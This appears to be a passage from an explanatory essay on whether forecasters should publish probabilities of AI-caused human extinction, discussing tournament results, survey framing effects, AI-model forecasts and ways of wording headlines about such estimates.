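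Other critics ask for less. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't act on these estimates. They want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, but not to stop publishing. Harford asks whether exchanging P(doom) values is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI.

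Put together, their arguments make a case for withholding:

1. No past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to supply a rate.
2. Nobody has an accepted model for calculating the probability.
3. Nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting extinction.
4. People who hear a percentage assume that expertise and evidence lie behind it.
5. Publishing a percentage therefore misleads them.

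### No past cases and no accepted model

The claim about past events is largely right. People have proposed comparisons with the extinctions of other animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

An estimate can express a forecaster's degree of belief, but some argue that a private belief isn't enough to justify government restrictions on what people do. In their view, the government owes those people a reason they could accept, and a forecaster feeling 10% sure doesn't give them one.

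A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to rarer large ones, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody can do the same for AI, because the unknowns concern future technology and how people will govern it.

Models exist for narrower harms. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to estimate how much AI raises the risk of particular kinds of harm, with cyberattacks as a test case. A single model can take specialists up to a month of part-time work. Its inputs are still expert judgments, so the model mostly makes the guesswork easier to inspect. This helps because a critic can dispute one step instead of the total.

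### Four months of argument

The most thorough attempt to estimate extinction risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on the relevant risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. They wrote down their reasons, argued in teams and could earn money for persuading others. Because the institute could not score forecasts about 2100 for decades, it also rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' answers.

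A summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar gives these medians, counting extinction as a population below 5,000 in the first three rows:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
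| Humanity goes extinct by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

Someone could quote either "12%" or "0.02%" from the same column and accurately call it the AI experts' estimate. The last row comes from a survey after the tournament. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median was 0.225% without the assumption about AGI, and adding that assumption more than quadrupled it.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, neither side in the debate had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when no result that could prove them wrong is due for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

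Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the numbers mainly reflect how much different groups worry. Alternatively, both sides may already have known the main arguments, which would fit Kestin and Soares's finding at Harvard that newcomers changed their estimates most. The format may not have helped either. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, former participants complained of hasty notes and slow replies, and one commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

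About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the gap between the two groups' medians may partly reflect who agreed to take part.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all shorter-term, had been settled, and both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

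Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had no significant correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. These results don't show that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. People can check forecasters' record on AI progress, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year were mostly close, but that record doesn't show whose extinction estimate to believe.

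Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary scoring can't detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse.

The number is so large because most of those forecasts concern likely or moderately likely events, on which the two agree. A test of only rare events would be much quicker. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and none happens. If 1% was right every time, the chance of that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred forecasts could therefore expose the habit, though someone who does well on bridge collapses and bank failures could still be wrong about AI.

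### From 2% to one in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, which is close to the AI experts' 3%.

In the follow-up "1 in X" experiment that AI Impacts discusses, people from the same sample first saw ten comparisons, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a lifetime risk of death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Their median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which is about 600,000 times lower than 2%.

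People's views of AI don't change that much between two surveys. Many respondents probably wanted to say "possible but very unlikely" and chose a number that seemed low on the scale they were given. On a percentage scale, 1% or 2% looks low, but after reading about lightning and presidents, one in a million doesn't look especially low.

The institute changed the format and added the comparisons at the same time, so either could have caused the drop. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing some people rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and showing other people common events as odds (1 in 6 for rolling a five).

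This is a stronger objection to public estimates than anything in Gold's post, because it suggests that most respondents had no number in mind until someone asked. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom had already thought about the question, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a far smaller effect would matter. If the comparisons cut the AI experts' 3% by a factor of only a hundred, the result would be 0.03%.

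### Forecasting smaller losses

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the source of the forecasts that Harford quoted, on September 11, 2026. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO uses the median forecast of four leading AI models. At launch, the median chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, while a panel of human experts had given 2% to a similar question.

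(The announcement has an error of its own. It credits Amodei with a 25% chance of "human extinction" within the next few decades, though he specified neither extinction nor a period.)

AIRO also forecasts smaller losses, such as AI incidents that together cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford mentions thresholds as low as a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People can count losses of that size, so the forecasts will build a track record over the years. The models are rerun every week, which may be why Harford found less than 5% for 2050 while the announcement had 6%.

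A good record on small losses might still be little help in estimating the risk of extinction. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths caused by AI would describe today's systems, while the worry is about future ones. Asteroid scientists can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones because the same physics governs both, but a self-driving car accident and a takeover by superintelligence may have almost nothing in common.

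The institute trusts AI forecasters partly because one matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison because the human scores date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, without the discussion and updating that superforecasters normally rely on. These criticisms are reasonable, though Good Judgment has a business reason to object because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

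The models may also be repeating what people have published. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put one of the AI Impacts extinction questions to 241 models. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat their training data and may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. A reader who asks a chatbot to check a published estimate of 10% could therefore get an answer that isn't independent of it.

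### What a percentage implies

Gold argues that most non-technical people hear "10%" from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, and assume it is an expert estimate. He points out that Hubinger graduated from college in 2019 and that no field has a track record of predicting extinction. Gold offers no data on what listeners assume, but the claim is plausible, given how many people misread a single-line inflation forecast as nearly certain.

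Readers can also read too much or too little into the word "expert". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Shendruk goes too far the other way in writing that expert guesses "aren't better than yours or mine". On the tournament's settled questions, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the level of someone in the bottom 3%. Expertise or forecasting skill evidently helps people predict the next few years, though it may not help them predict 2100.

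The possibility that people read too much into percentages isn't reason enough for researchers to withhold them, because the alternatives can mislead too. If Hubinger had written only that AI poses "a serious risk", one reader could have imagined 0.1% and another 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that numbers don't help either, since they would call someone an optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousandth of Lina Khan's 15%. But without Khan's number, they could not have discovered that they disagreed with her about what counts as optimistic.

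*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting separately what the evidence supports, what it rules out and what it leaves unknown. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. A person asked to estimate the probability of rolling a star might say one in three, based on the visible sides. But of the die's six sides, only one is known to have a star, two are known to be blank and three are unknown.

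Experts with very different states of knowledge can likewise give the same 25% estimate for extinction. One might have 25% certainty that it will happen, 75% that it won't, and no ignorance. Another might have 0.1% certainty that it will, 0.3% that it won't, and 99.6% ignorance. Both could report 25%, because the second expert's 0.1% is a quarter of their 0.4% total certainty. Lohn advises also asking how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against.

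### Decisions that need some odds

Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and help prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. On cost alone, the rule is worth having if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. A government that rejects it as too expensive is assuming the reduction would be smaller, even if it never states a number.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help whether the risk is high or negligible. This approach is sensible for measures that require little sacrifice, but it can't settle whether to halt AI development, which would sacrifice a great deal if the danger is small and might save everyone if it is large. They answer that people who want to restrict freedom have to justify their estimates first. But they also say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, and one of their readers objected that this, too,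 is a confident judgment about the odds.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers shows how someone can use probabilities without having settled on one. In October 2026, Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explained why he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He wasn't an expert and didn't know how worried to be. But if mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1%, he reasoned, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. (He must mean 0.1 percentage points. Cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of itself would save about 800,000.)

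Gowers had avoided the subject partly because he feared what he might conclude. He wondered whether he could face his baby grandson without trying to reduce the risk if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years. He then worked through objections and the replies to them. His own main objection had been that AI would need to want to kill people, but he came to see this as a typical first thought with standard rebuttals that need answering. He wrote that he was far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

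Katja Grace has argued that researchers' general belief in a non-negligible risk is more informative than the exact percentage. The tournament's results partly support her. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters', but both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among different risks.

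But calling a risk "non-negligible" also requires a rough idea of its probability. Most people would call 3% non-negligible and one in 30 million negligible, and the survey of graduates produced answers near both. Grace's argument depends on AI researchers giving steadier answers than the public, and no one has yet tested this by trying the odds format on them.

### One headline, five ways

Suppose a researcher says that if companies build superintelligence, there is about a 15% chance that it will kill everyone by 2100, and that the chance could reasonably be anywhere from 5% to 30%. A newspaper prints "15% chance AI wipes out humanity, researcher warns". An editor could have written any of these instead:

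| Form | Headline |
|---|---|
| Full statement | If companies build superintelligence, 15% chance it kills everyone by 2100, researcher says |
| Range | If companies build superintelligence, 5–30% chance it kills everyone by 2100, researcher says |
| Verbal scale | Superintelligence "unlikely" to kill everyone by 2100, researcher says |
| Words and numbers | Superintelligence "unlikely" (under 33% chance) to kill everyone by 2100, researcher says |
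| Scenario | How superintelligence could slip out of human control |

The best default is to publish an estimate with its event, horizon and any conditions, because readers can't recover details that the headline and article leave out. Several headlines about Hubinger had room for both the event and the horizon. "Catastrophe" shouldn't replace "kills everyone", because it can also describe much smaller harms. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 risk areas, but a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, according to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*.

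Stating the conditions behind an estimate can also make it more useful. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, and fell to 0.4% if developers and governments also adopted certain safeguards. The researchers found that models had already passed one of the ability tests, which the median respondent hadn't expected until after 2030. A reader who knew the conditions could adjust the estimate after that finding and see which safeguards might reduce the risk.

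The experiments on official statistics support giving a range, which reduced trust only slightly, but nobody has tested a range around an extinction estimate. A range works better with the best guess included, as in "about 15%, and perhaps 5% to 30%". For a survey, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* recommends showing how the answers were distributed, which gives readers more information than an average.

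The verbal scale comes from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, which uses "unlikely" for anything below 33% and "very unlikely" for anything below 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the panel's terms in 24 countries. People read them as closer to 50% than the panel intended, and printing the numerical range beside each term brought their readings closer to the intended meaning. In an earlier American experiment, readings also varied with people's politics and views on climate change.

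The scale works badly for AI risk. It labels a 15% chance of everyone dying "unlikely", which sounds like good news in a headline, although some readers will take the word to mean 40%. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything under 1%, including both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the public's one in 30 million. If an editor wants words, the experiments favor adding numbers to them, and the researcher's own 15% is then more informative than the panel's "under 33%".

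Scenarios can help planners consider possibilities that a forecast leaves out. Harford retells the story of a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but hadn't thought seriously about whether mainframes or laptops and game consoles would meet it. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't have helped them. A scenario can also give officials something to work on. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks.

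Readers may supply their own probability when none is given, especially if the story is detailed. A single line under the title of *AI 2027* giving its authors' median dates might have prevented much of the confusion about the year.
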